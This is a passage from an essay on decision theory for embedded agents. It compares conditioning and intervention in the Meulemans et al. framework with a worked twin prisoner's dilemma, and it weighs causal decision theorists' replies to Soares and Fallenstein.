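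In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the agent credences over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's acts and its percepts. To choose an act, the agent has to derive from these credences a rule for predicting percepts from acts. It can do this by conditioning on the act or by intervening, which means updating its credences on its percepts but not on its acts.

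Intervening requires information that conditioning doesn't. Suppose an agent is playing a prisoner's dilemma against its twin and gives credence 0.5 each to a universe where both cooperate and one where both defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If the agent conditions on its act, it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1. To intervene, it has to know what would happen if it cooperated in the universe where it always defects, and a probability distribution over what does happen there doesn't contain this information. If the modeller adds the assumption that the twin's choice in each universe would stay the same whatever the agent did, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and defecting 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

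Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models predict conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They leave out functional theory because it is hard to formalise in their framework. To keep conditioning well defined, they require the agent to give every possible history some probability, which including one completely random universe ensures. But if an act occurs only in the random universe, the agent judges its consequences entirely by that universe, much as the agent on the left path judges the right path by the cosmic rays.

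Both of these models represent history as an alternating sequence of acts and percepts, so an act's place in the sequence identifies it, and there is no need to find it among transistors. In a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory, because it assumes so little.

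### What the replies answer

A causal decision theorist can reply that an agent may treat its act as free of prior causes while it deliberates. This answers the question about determinism, because the agent can evaluate an act without explaining what would cause it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies causal theory to a version of the smoking problem in which the lesion affects the agent's decision rule, and holds that smoking is still the right choice. But a programmer still wouldn't know which event to free from its causes. The reply also makes the overheating case worse, because the robot's mistake was to treat its movement as free of the search that produced it.

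An engineer might answer that a simple model with one act variable is good enough. Soares and Fallenstein concede that such a model may be a fine shortcut for practical decisions, and it is probably enough for most machines. The engineer built the output channel, so she knows where it is. She can also check her model without decision theory, by making the robot plan and follow each path a hundred times and recording how often it shuts down. If her graph predicts 15% for both paths and she observes 30% and 0%, she needs a different act variable.

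This shows that people can build causal agents, but not that the theory defines the best act for any agent in any environment. Building them also depends on an engineer outside the system who can redraw the graph. An agent that moves itself onto new machines would have to redraw its own graph, and causal decision theory includes no instructions for doing so.

Other defenders say that a standard of rational choice doesn't have to explain how to build an agent. Schwarz would build an agent for a world like ours that follows causal decision theory and cares about what happens to others, but his reasons for that design don't settle which choice is rational for an agent that cares only about itself.

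This doesn't answer Soares and Fallenstein, because they ask for a standard too. In everyday cases, a judge can apply the standard without locating anything in a physical model, since "she took both boxes" is clear enough. But to assess the three voting machines, the judge would first have to decide whether they are one agent or three.
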